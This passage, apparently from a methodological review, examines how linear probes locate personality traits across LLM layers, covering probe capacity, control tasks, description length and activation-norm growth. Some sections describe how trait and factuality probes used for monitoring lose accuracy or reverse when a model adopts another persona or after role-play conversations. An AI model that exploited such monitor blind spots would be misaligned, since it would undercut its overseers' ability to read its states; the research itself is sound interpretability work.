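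However, the properties appeared in a similar order across models, which noise would not produce. With words averaged over sentences, frequency and other measures of word use came early, while concreteness, pleasantness and social meaning came later. Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked the properties by centre of mass in each model and correlated the rankings. The correlation was above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type, where 1 would mean an identical order. The rankings still agreed without the measures of frequency and of how varied a word's contexts are, which make up 16 of the 58 properties. With isolated words, the correlations were noisier.

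This comparison avoids many of the problems in trait studies because it tests all the properties on the same words and token positions, with the same type of probe and the same score. Neither example length nor distance to the token can therefore explain the order. The results do not fit the hypothesis that all properties share one depth curve.

All ten models received the same words and ratings, so any quirk of the data would affect all of them. Many of the properties overlap, as frequency does with familiarity and the age at which people learn a word, so the study offers far fewer than 58 independent comparisons. The information was also more concentrated in some models than in others, with broad profiles in RoBERTa and sharp peaks in the middle layers of Qwen3 32B.

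A larger limitation for the question of traits is that these are properties of words. A model can represent "cruel" as unpleasant without behaving cruelly, and Tikhomirova and Wulff note that they did not test behaviour. The order they found is also mainly between two broad groups, with facts about a word's use becoming readable at earlier layers than its emotional, sensory and social meaning. Agreeableness and extraversion would presumably both belong to the second group. The result therefore makes it plausible that a trait becomes readable later than the frequency of the words that express it, but gives little reason to expect one personality trait to become readable later than another.

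### Profiles outside the assistant role

Context includes the role the model is playing. Most trait studies compute their directions while the model answers as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) recomputed them after prompting models to adopt other personas, and found that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the persona. The differences were consistent across traits and personas, and corresponded to differences in how well probes worked and how steering changed behaviour.

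A changed direction does not necessarily mean a changed depth. If the researchers fit new probes under each persona, a trait may be equally readable at every layer although its direction has turned. If they keep the assistant's probes, the separation between examples with and without the trait becomes

w(l)·Δμ′(l) = |w(l)|·|Δμ′(l)|·cos θ(l)

where w(l) is the assistant's probe direction at layer l, Δμ′(l) is the difference between the two groups' averages under the new persona, and θ(l) is the angle between them. Suppose cos θ is 0.9 at layer 10 and 0.3 at layer 25. With the other factors equal, the old probe loses a tenth of its separation at layer 10 and more than two-thirds at layer 25. A layer that was best for the assistant could then be a poor choice for monitoring the model in another role, even if the trait was still easy to read there with a new probe.

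In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such a change layer by layer, for factuality rather than a trait. They trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions, then replayed conversations in which an AI claimed to be conscious or described itself as a god. For questions about the conversation's topic, the probe ranked incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones. General science questions were largely unaffected. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, where factuality first became reliably readable, and persisted through the later layers, so the context changed what the direction meant at roughly the same layers where the probe had worked before.

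Some directions carry over between roles. Gilg and colleagues applied their probe for the default assistant's preferences to Gemma while it played an evil character. The character's preferences were slightly negatively correlated with the assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. Across seven personas, every probe predicted another persona's preferences better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would explain. But when the researchers compared the default Qwen 3.5 122B with a version made sadistic by further training, a probe trained on either one had essentially no success predicting the other's preferences. This comparison differed from the Gemma test in both the model and the way the persona was created, so it does not show which difference mattered.

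The default role may also make different traits look alike. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found a direction in activation space that runs from roles close to the default assistant, such as consultant and analyst, to roles unlike it, such as hermit and ghost. Traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" lie towards the assistant's end, and "dramatic" and "subversive" towards the other. Asking a model to be either dramatic or subversive may move it away from the assistant. If so, probes for the two traits would partly detect the same departure from the default role, which would make their layer profiles similar. Fitting both probes within several fixed personas would help separate the traits from the role.

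Changing the prompt does not always move the peak. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, the peak stayed at layer 20 whether the prompt named a trait, a character or both. However, that curve pools the traits, so shifts in opposite directions for individual traits could have cancelled out.

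## Probe capacity: when the classifier supplies the answer

Part of a probe's good score can come from what it learns from its training examples, rather than from what the model's activations encode. Suppose a layer's vectors encode only which word the model is reading. With enough labelled text, a probe can still tag parts of speech well by learning from the labels that "dog" is usually a noun and "arrive" a verb. A probe for agreeableness could likewise learn that "thanks" often appears in text labelled agreeable.

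A probe's capacity is how much it can learn in this way. It depends on the form of the probe, the number of inputs, the amount of training data and any penalty on large weights. Capacity can vary with depth even when researchers use the same probe throughout, so it could create false differences between layers.

### Sixty examples in 4,096 dimensions

The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and the study of Big Five questionnaire items had 60 statements. To fit a linear probe perfectly to 60 examples with labels of +1 and −1, it is enough to solve

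w·h(i) + b = y(i), for i = 1, …, 60

These are 60 equations with 4,097 unknowns. If the vectors are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignment such as three points on a line, a solution exists for every possible labelling, including one decided by coin tosses. Training accuracy can therefore reach 100% at nearly every layer whatever the label means. (An exception is the embedding layer when every prompt ends in the same token.)

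Larger data sets have the same problem. A linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position, and half of all labellings of 8,194 such points. Ju and colleagues trained on 3,360 examples, so their probe for Llama 3.1 8B could also have fitted random labels perfectly. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) expect most probes to reach almost perfect training accuracy.

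Only scores on held-out examples are informative, and these have sampling error. If a probe's true accuracy is 0.90 and it makes 60 independent held-out predictions, the standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 60) ≈ 0.04

so a 95% interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.98. When researchers hold out one statement at a time, the 60 probes share nearly all their training data, so the predictions are not fully independent and the true error may be larger.

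Testing two layers on the same statements allows a more precise comparison, because only the statements on which their probes disagree matter. Zhu and colleagues use McNemar's test to make this comparison. Suppose the probe at layer 12 is right on five statements that the probe at layer 20 gets wrong, and the reverse happens on two. Layer 12 leads by 5 percentage points, but the test statistic is (5 − 2)² / (5 + 2) ≈ 1.3, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the probes kept disagreeing at the same rate, a study would need about 360 test statements for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

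To decide how much training data to use, Zhu and colleagues suggest running a small pilot and taking half the difference between the two scores as a margin. A theoretical bound then gives the number of examples needed to keep each score within that margin of its best possible value. At 4,096 dimensions, they calculate that a margin of 0.05 requires about 40,000 examples. They count 2³² × 4,097 possible probes. But if each of 4,097 weights can take 2³² values, there are (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ possible probes, and the same formula gives about 73 million examples. Such bounds cover the worst case, so neither number is a practical target. A learning curve, which shows how the held-out score changes as training data is added, is a better guide to whether a trait study has enough examples.

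### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Using the 45 tags from a part-of-speech tagging task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. The random tags follow no grammatical pattern, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe that memorises tags can also score well on held-out text.

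Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. A linear probe and a small neural network with one hidden layer tagged real parts of speech almost equally well, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%, giving selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. The neural network's high score on real tags is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's that the probed model encodes parts of speech.

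Dropout, a common method of reducing overfitting by randomly switching off inputs during training, did not reliably make neural-network probes more selective. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did, lowering accuracy on random tags by 12.2 points and on real tags by only 0.1.

The same measurements also show that the layer with the highest accuracy can differ from the layer with the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers above its word vectors, and compared these layers with an untrained recurrent network that received the same word vectors. The table gives the linear probe's results in per cent.

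| Source of the vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than one on layer 2, but its selectivity is 5.4 points lower. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the layer 1 probe may be more accurate because individual words are easier to identify in that layer, which helps the probe guess their tags. Layer 2 may represent parts of speech just as well.

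However, layer 2 leads in selectivity only because its probe scores lower on random tags. A layer can gain selectivity by losing information about individual words, even if it represents grammar no better. High selectivity means that a probe does well with little help from word identity, not necessarily that the property is easiest to read at that layer.

The most selective layer can also depend on the probe. On a second task, finding the word that another word attaches to grammatically, a simple bilinear probe was slightly more selective on layer 1 than on layer 2 (6.7 against 6.2), but a neural network probe with one hidden layer was more selective on layer 2 than on layer 1 (1.4 against −1.0).

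*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a control score reflects only the probe. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. A control score depends on both the probe's ability to memorise and how easily words can be identified in the activations, which varies by layer.

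### Counting the bits a probe needs

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both a probe's score and the effort needed to reach a good one. They imagine two people who both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, a short message is enough.

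In the version called online coding, the procedure is as follows:

1. Send the first block of labels without any prediction, at log₂K bits per label for K possible labels.
2. Let both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂p bits.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels have been sent.

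The description length is the total:

L = t₁·log₂K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | activations, probe trained so far)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. A probe that learns quickly makes the later blocks cheap. Invented numbers for 400 examples and a yes-or-no trait show the effect:

| Examples sent | Probe trained on | Layer A: bits per label | Layer B: bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
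| 50 | nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Total bits** | | **110** | **175** |

By the last block, the probe does equally well at both layers, so an ordinary profile based on 200 training examples would show a tie. The description length is shorter at layer A because the probe needed fewer examples there. Sending the labels without a probe would take 400 bits, so the labels compress by a factor of 3.6 at layer A and 2.3 at layer B.

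Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment on ELMo with a large neural-network probe. On the word vectors below the first layer, the probe scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so the random tags seemed better represented by accuracy alone. Description length gave the opposite ranking, with 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, because the probe needed many examples to memorise the random tags.

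Which of ELMo's upper layers had the higher accuracy depended on the random seed. Layer 1 led by 97.48% to 97.31% with one seed, and layer 2 led by 97.48% to 97.38% with another. The description length was shorter at layer 1 (96 kilobits against 115) and varied little between seeds. This ranking is the reverse of the one based on selectivity, which puts layer 2 first for this probe too.

Variational coding, an alternative method, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Voita and Titov stress that the two methods agree. Their overall trends match, but the best layer depends on the method for two of the seven language tasks, labelling names and classifying relations between words, where the differences between layers are small. Description length is steadier than accuracy, but it can't show which layer is best when the layers score almost the same.

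*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) used online coding to compare every layer of three 12-layer models on five language tasks. In all three, compression started low, rose towards the middle and declined near the output. The centre of mass was generally earlier in XLNet than in BERT, and later in ELECTRA. The researchers suggest that differences in training objectives explain this, since BERT and XLNet must recover the original words at the top of the network while ELECTRA must detect replaced ones. A depth measured in one model may therefore not apply to another of the same size, even with a careful probe.

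No trait study described so far reports description lengths, and small data sets would make them noisy. With 60 examples, the early blocks would contain only a few labels each, and the total could depend heavily on the order of the examples. A short description length also does not show that the probe found the trait. If every extraverted prompt contains the word "extravert", the probe will learn the label from that word after very few examples.

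### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that probes should be kept weak. They argue that if the purpose of probing is to measure how much information activations contain about a property, the best probe is the one that predicts that property most accurately, and a weaker probe only gives a worse estimate. On this view, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the answer in the activations.

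They then show that this purpose makes probing a model rather pointless. If different sentences always produce different vectors, the sentence S can in principle be recovered from its vectors R. The mutual information I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, must then be the same for both:

I(T; R) = I(T; S)

where T is the property. A perfect probe would reveal how much the sentence says about the property and nothing about the model. Nikolaou and colleagues' later proof about prompts and their vectors supports the assumption. Applied to layers, the argument implies that a perfect probe with access to all the token vectors would produce a flat profile.

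Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. A lookup table that returns each word's tag from the training data would solve the random-tag task as well as possible. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Their alternative is a control function, which removes something from the activations and measures the loss:

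gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Here c replaces each vector from BERT with a fixed vector for the word alone, so the gain measures the information that context adds. The true gain can't be negative, since the word can be recovered from BERT's vector. But for part-of-speech tagging, they estimated a positive gain over fixed word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and a negative one in several others. They attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set.

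Those impossible values are a good argument for the other view of probing, that a real probe measures how easily information can be extracted. BERT's vectors contained the information, but the probes could not extract it as easily. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this view and call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. V-information is one such definition, because it specifies the family of probes in advance. Description length is another, because it increases with the number of examples a probe needs.

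Ease of extraction also matters for most uses of a layer profile. Someone building a monitor, for example, wants a layer where a simple classifier works with the available data. Which layer is best then depends on the kind of probe and the amount of training data, so researchers need to report both. According to Belinkov, later work found that control tasks and control functions are almost equivalent in theory and in practice, so the choice between them matters less than the choice of probe.

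### Untrained models and random projections

A probe can score well on an untrained network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the probe's score on real tags was within 0.3 points of its score using ELMo's second layer. The untrained network's random connections had mixed in some context while leaving individual words easy to identify, so the probe could learn to match words to tags itself. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of a model shows how much of the score the input and architecture can produce without training.

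Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and replaced the weights above them with random ones. The tagging probe's accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. In the randomised model, the description lengths at layers 1 and 2 were nearly identical on every task, so the differences between these layers in ELMo came from training.

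Probe scores can vary by layer even in an untrained transformer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) probed Pythia models for a sign that they had memorised particular texts. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the score peaked at 0.643 at depth four. An untrained copy cannot have memorised anything, but its score was 0.327 at the first layer and fell to −0.042 at the last. A study that probed only the trained model could mistake part of the early signal for memorisation.

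The same study ran two further controls on larger models. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 0.5 at all depths. The second control measured how easily the texts could be told apart for reasons other than memorisation, and it rose to about 0.7 in the middle of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in the middle of Mistral 7B. Probes for memorisation scored higher than both controls. But the second control peaked in the middle layers, where trait studies often report their peaks, and the shuffled-label control did not show this pattern.

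Randomising part of a model can show where the information a probe reads came from. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained recurrent networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. In one version, the probe scored 82.5% when the network started with pretrained word vectors and 61.4% when it started with random ones, with chance at 50%. Most of the tense information the probe could read therefore came from the word vectors, not from learning the task. The equivalent in a trait study would be to keep a model's trained embeddings and randomise the layers above them.

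A random projection reduces the probe's capacity without changing the model. It multiplies every activation vector by the same random matrix, shortening each one from, for example, 4,096 numbers to 64. A linear probe on 64 inputs can fit every possible labelling of at most 65 examples in general position. Yu and colleagues included this control in their study of social judgements, and probes trained on the original activations generally scored higher than probes trained on the projected ones.

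However, the projection discards information as well as capacity. If a trait occupies a few directions among thousands, the projection mixes them with everything else. The score may then fall, possibly to chance, even if the original probe memorised nothing and the trait is easy to read along the right direction. A trait that remains readable after projection probably accounts for a large share of the differences between examples.

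### The same probe at different layers

Using one kind of probe with one penalty does not give every layer a probe of equal capacity. In ridge regression, a common linear probe that penalises large weights, the effective number of parameters is

df = Σ s(j) / (s(j) + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and s(j) is the sum of the squared activations along the jth main direction of variation, after subtracting the average. A direction with much more variation than λ counts as almost one full parameter, and a direction with much less hardly counts.

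Suppose that two layers have the same total variation, 100,000, and that λ is 1,000. At layer A, the variation lies in 10 directions with 10,000 each. At layer B, it lies in 1,000 directions with 100 each. The effective number of parameters is then

- layer A: 10 × 10,000/11,000 ≈ 9
- layer B: 1,000 × 100/1,100 ≈ 91

The probe at layer B is about ten times as flexible, although its form and penalty are the same. It may overfit more and score worse when there are few examples, or detect a trait that the less flexible probe misses when there are many. Either way, the two scores differ for a reason unrelated to how clearly the layers represent the trait. A change in the overall size of the activations has a similar effect, because it changes every s(j) but not λ.

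Such differences may explain why the choice of score mattered in Tikhomirova and Wulff's encoder models. The last fifth of the network held 29.66% of the best layers by raw R² but only 7.41% by selectivity. Both counts use the same scores on the real ratings, so the shift must come from differences across layers in the scores on shuffled ratings.

In that study, selectivity works almost the opposite way to Hewitt and Liang's. The words in the test set were new to the probe, so memorising shuffled ratings could only lower its score. R² on shuffled ratings ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, where 0 is the score for always predicting the average. Selectivity is the real score minus the shuffled score, so a negative shuffled score raises it. Suppose an early layer scores 0.50 on the real ratings and −0.30 on shuffled ones, while a late layer scores 0.52 and −0.05. Selectivity is then higher for the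 early layer (0.80) than for the late one (0.57), because the early layer's probe overfitted noise more.

Late layers were best less often when probes were scored by selectivity. This is good evidence that the probes overfit more at some layers than at others, but poor evidence that selectivity found the right layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff tuned the penalty for each probe, but only between 1,000 and 10,000, and that range may have suited some layers better than others. In decoder models, late layers were best about equally often whichever score was used.

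Researchers can test for this problem by tuning the penalty separately at each layer over a wide range and checking that the chosen values do not cluster at the ends of that range. They can also redraw the profile with different amounts of training data. If a trait peaks at layer 12 with 100 examples and at layer 20 with 2,000, the peak depends on the probe's capacity, and comparing it with another trait's peak is meaningful only if both probes had similar data.

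### Random labels for whole texts

Control tasks are harder to apply to traits than to words. The original version relies on words recurring, so that a probe that memorises a random tag for "dog" can use it in a new sentence. But in a trait study, each example is usually a whole text that appears only once. Belinkov notes that control tasks are particularly suited to properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to sentences.

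A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describes the control as assigning random labels to inputs. For whole texts, this usually means shuffling the labels, and probes then score near chance, as expected. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on a three-way task in 13 models. The probes scored 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and an average of 0.332 with shuffled ones, almost exactly chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes at every layer of small models and also found scores at the baseline, with no pattern across layers.

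If the control score is at chance at every layer, selectivity adds nothing to a comparison of layers, because it subtracts the same amount from each layer's score, as a single text-only baseline would. Shuffling is still useful for finding errors, such as duplicate texts in the training and test sets. It also shows how an uninformative probe actually scores, which may differ from nominal chance. When researchers hold out one statement at a time from a balanced set, the held-out statement's class is slightly under-represented in training, which can push an uninformative probe's score below nominal chance.

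A closer equivalent for traits would assign random labels to something that recurs across texts, such as the fictional characters in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, each of whom had many answers but only one score per trait. Researchers could give each character a random extraversion score, train a probe on some of the answers, and test it on others from the same characters. Accurate predictions would mean that the probe can identify Hermione Granger's answers and output the number assigned to her. Characters may be easier to identify at some layers than at others, so accuracy on this control could vary by layer, unlike accuracy on simply shuffled labels.

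Researchers can prevent this memorising by keeping each character entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, split their data by question in this way because activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. Ravichander and colleagues split by word, so that the words carrying a grammatical property in training did not carry it in the test. Trait adjectives and conversation topics could be split the same way. Splitting by character would leave far fewer independent test cases than the number of texts suggests. If 406 characters each answer 20 questions and a quarter of the characters are held out for testing, the test set has about 2,000 answers but only about 100 characters, and the error bars should reflect the number of characters.

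## Activation size: how growing norms imitate growing trait signals

Activation vectors in a model's late layers are often several times longer than those in its early layers. The distance between extraverted and introverted examples grows with the vectors, even when the two groups overlap as much as they do in the early layers.

The AUROC of a fixed probe avoids this problem, but scale affects several other quantities that researchers plot by layer.

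### Why the residual stream gets longer

Each block adds its output f to the residual stream h, and the squared length of the sum is

|h + f|² = |h|² + 2h·f + |f|²

The stream gets shorter only if f points against h strongly enough for the middle term to outweigh the last one. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) argues that successive updates are unlikely to do this consistently in a high-dimensional space. Even an update at right angles to the stream lengthens it. A 32-layer model has 64 blocks, each of which adds its output to the starting vector. If all 65 vectors had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, their sum would have length √65, or about 8. If they all pointed the same way, it would have length 65.

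To keep up with the growing stream, later blocks would have to produce larger outputs. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that this requires larger weights, because each block's input is normalised, and that most training procedures discourage large weights through weight decay. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that the stream grew rapidly while the blocks' outputs grew more slowly. Each layer's contribution relative to the stream dropped sharply around the middle of the network and recovered only in the last few layers.

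*LayerRoPE* (2026) proposes that the growth is also useful, interpreting it as a sign that the network has learned to encode how deep each layer is. After normalising the stream, a model multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, and in Llama 2 7B these gains vary regularly with depth.

Norms grow much more in some models than in others. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the growth in OLMo-2 1B, a 16-layer open model. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) and *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) give figures for six others.

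| Model | Growth in activation norm | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5-fold | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| GPT-J | 3.1-fold | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Pythia | 3.7-fold | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| GPT-2 small | 4.3-fold | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 4.4-fold | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| OLMo-2 1B | about 8-fold | Reblitz-Richardson |
| Llama | 8.8-fold | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |

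The studies covered different ranges of layers, so the ranking is only approximate. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, for example, measured five layers per model and stopped before the final ones. In OLMo-2 1B, including the last layer would raise the measured growth from about 8-fold to nearly 13-fold.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure, with the average norm in Llama 3.2 1B rising from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. That model has only 16 layers, so at least one reported detail must be wrong, and the hundredfold growth is not reliable evidence about Llama 3.2 1B.

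The extra length does not give the model a stronger signal. Figliolia and Millidge note that each block normalises its input, so two streams with similar directions but different lengths lead to similar outputs. If the two groups of examples move apart only because all the vectors have grown, the next block's normalised input is much the same as it would have been without the growth.

### Outlier dimensions and the shared component

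In many models, a few coordinates of the activations, known as outlier dimensions, have far larger values than the rest for almost any input. They contribute to a large component that all activations at a layer share. Researchers can estimate this component by averaging the activations over many texts.

A single outlier dimension can dominate a vector. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, where the last is always 100 and the others vary from text to text with a typical size of 1. The last coordinate then accounts for 10,000 of the squared length of 14,095, or 71%. Two unrelated texts would have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, although the outlier dimension carries no information about either text.

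Whole tokens can be outliers too. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much activation norms varied three-quarters of the way through seven models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the norms' standard deviation was 8% of their average across the last tokens of different prompts, but 140% across all prompt tokens. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the figures were 7% and 479%. Much of this variation comes from the first token, which can have a disproportionately large norm in Llama and Qwen models.

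The first token's large activation matters for studies that average activations over a prompt. If every prompt opens with the same start marker, the marker's vector is always the same, because the first token cannot attend to later ones. The average over T tokens therefore includes that vector divided by T. If the marker's vector is 100 times as long as a typical token's, it contributes 5 typical lengths to the average in a 20-token prompt and 2.5 in a 40-token prompt. A linear probe could use this difference to detect prompt length, most easily at layers where the marker's vector is largest. Leaving the first token out of the average removes this cue.

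### Distances between groups

Suppose that the vectors at a late layer are s times as long as those at an early layer but otherwise the same. The distance between the averages of the two groups is then

|sμ₁ − sμ₀| = s·|μ₁ − μ₀|

This distance rises with depth in proportion to the norm. Every trait measured on similar text would show the same rise, so the effect is more likely to make traits in general seem to sit in late layers than to make them seem different from one another.

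Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated a version of this effect by testing how much random noise a probe could tolerate. The study trained probes on OLMo-2 1B to distinguish the sentences in 240 pairs, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", then added increasing noise to the test activations until accuracy fell below 0.6. Accuracy without noise was high at every layer, but after 36,000 training steps the late layers tolerated 7.1 times as much noise as the early ones. Earlier in training, the ratio was 14.7.

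Most of this difference came from scale. Noise of a fixed size disturbs a short vector more than a long one. When the study rescaled each layer's activations to the same root-mean-square size and retrained the probes, the ratio stayed between 1.8 and 3.1 throughout training. At 8 of the 37 stages tested, noise tolerance no longer increased steadily from early to middle to late layers.

Reblitz-Richardson does not treat the remaining twofold difference as real either, because the correction equalises the size of activations across layers but not how their variation is distributed across directions. If activations vary mainly in a few directions at one layer and in hundreds at another, the same noise can affect the two layers' probes differently.

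### A penalty that weakens with depth

An L2 penalty discourages a probe from using large weights. The probe minimises its total error plus λ|w|², where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the activations are s times as long, the probe can make the same predictions with weights s times smaller. Writing those weights as w = v/s gives

w·(sh) = v·h and λ|w|² = (λ/s²)·|v|²

If activations grow by a factor of s, a fixed L2 penalty of λ on the probe's weights has the same effect as a penalty of λ/s² on a probe trained on the original activations. Growth by a factor of 100 reduces the effective penalty by a factor of 10,000, and the eightfold growth in OLMo-2 1B reduces it by a factor of 64.

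Such a reduction can greatly increase a probe's capacity. In the earlier ridge regression example, a probe with a penalty of 1,000 had 91 effective parameters at a layer with 1,000 equal directions of variation. If the activations at that layer were eight times as long, the same probe would have 865.

This effect can make two traits peak at different layers, unlike the effect on distances. Suppose layer 20 holds the same vectors as layer 5 but ten times as long, so both layers hold the same information about each trait. If the researchers set λ to 1,000 at both layers, the effective penalty is 1,000 at layer 5 and 10 at layer 20. A trait with a small, noisy data set may need the stronger penalty to avoid overfitting, so its probe scores best at layer 5. A trait with many clean examples may do better with the weaker penalty and peak at layer 20.

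Removing the penalty does not always solve the problem, because many researchers train probes for a fixed number of steps. In plain gradient descent, making activations s times as long makes the first weight update s times as large and the resulting change in the probe's output s² times as large. Probes at late layers, where activations are longer, therefore learn faster, and those at early layers may still be undertrained when training stops. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam reduce this dependence on scale but do not remove it.

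### Mixing weights that favour short vectors

Some probes receive a weighted mixture of layers, as Tenney and colleagues' did:

mixture = Σ a(l)·h(l), with Σ a(l) = 1

The probe learns the weights a(l) during training, and researchers have interpreted a large weight as a sign that the layer holds much of the relevant information. But a layer with short vectors needs a larger weight to contribute as much as a layer with long vectors. If one layer's vectors have length 1 and another's have length 50, equal contributions require weights of about 0.98 and 0.02. On a plot of the weights, nearly all the information would then appear to be in the layer with the shorter vectors.

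Fayyaz and colleagues measured the norms of 500 tokens in XLNet and found that the embedding layer's vectors were far shorter than those of the other layers. An earlier study by Toshniwal and colleagues had found a large mixing weight on this layer for coreference and concluded that XLNet relies heavily on its input embeddings for that task. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the large weight compensated for the short vectors and did not show how much information the embeddings contained. BERT's norms were much more even across layers, but they warn that even small differences could affect the weights.

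When a model's norms grow with depth, mixing weights are biased towards early layers and distances between groups towards late ones. Two studies of the same trait in the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about where it sits. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest normalising each layer's vectors before mixing them, but for their own comparison they measured description lengths at each layer separately instead of mixing layers.

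### Cosine similarity and the shared component

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors, so it may seem to be the obvious solution. It does remove the effect of overall scale, but it remains sensitive to the component that all activations share. Let m be that component, and let the averages of the two groups be m + δ/2 and m − δ/2, where δ is the difference due to the trait. If δ is at right angles to m, then

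cos(μ₁, μ₀) = (|m|² − |δ|²/4) / (|m|² + |δ|²/4)

When the shared component m is much longer than the trait signal δ, the cosine similarity between the groups is close to 1 regardless of the trait. With lengths of 100 and 10, the similarity is 0.995. At another layer where m is only half as long, it is 0.980. A researcher who plots 1 minus the similarity would see the difference between the groups rise fourfold, from 0.005 to 0.020, although δ has not changed.

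Small changes in formatting can reverse the direction of a cosine profile. Liu and colleagues compared 450 prompts from XSTest, a test of needless refusals, with and without a final question mark. Cosine similarity fell from 1.0 to 0.6 across the network with the question mark, but rose from 0.0 to 0.6 without it. The starting values make sense if the vectors came from the last token, since prompts that end in the same question mark have the same embedding there. The prompts meant the same thing in both versions, so at least one of the two trends is a poor guide to their meaning.

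Subtracting the layer's average activation removes the shared component, but it does not make a comparison of two groups informative. If the groups are the same size, subtracting m leaves δ/2 and −δ/2, whose cosine similarity is −1 at every layer. Centring is more useful for comparing many traits with one another. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* checked whether a shared component affected its comparison of 385 trait directions at layer 20. The average of the directions was only 6.8% as long as a typical direction, and subtracting it changed the match with human data only from 0.7647 to 0.7645. A shared component therefore does not explain the match at that layer. This check covered only the trait directions, so raw activations may still share a large component.

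### Personas in the final third of three models

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known claim that personas sit in late layers. The study covered 14 personas: the Big Five traits, five ethical positions such as utilitarianism, and four political positions such as conservatism. For each persona, it used statements written by a language model, half of which matched the persona. For agreeableness, a matching statement is "Everyone should be treated with kindness, dignity and respect", and a non-matching one is "I rudely insist on having things done my own way".

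They ran the statements through Llama 3 8B, Granite 7B and Mistral 7B, all instruction-tuned models with 32 layers, and kept the last token's vector at each layer. In each of five runs, they sampled 100 matching and 100 non-matching statements, reduced the vectors to their main directions of variation with principal component analysis, and measured how well the two groups separated. They concluded that large differences appear only in the final third of the layers.

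Cintas and colleagues used four measures, and only one of them, the distance between the groups' centres, depends on scale. The silhouette score compares each example's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

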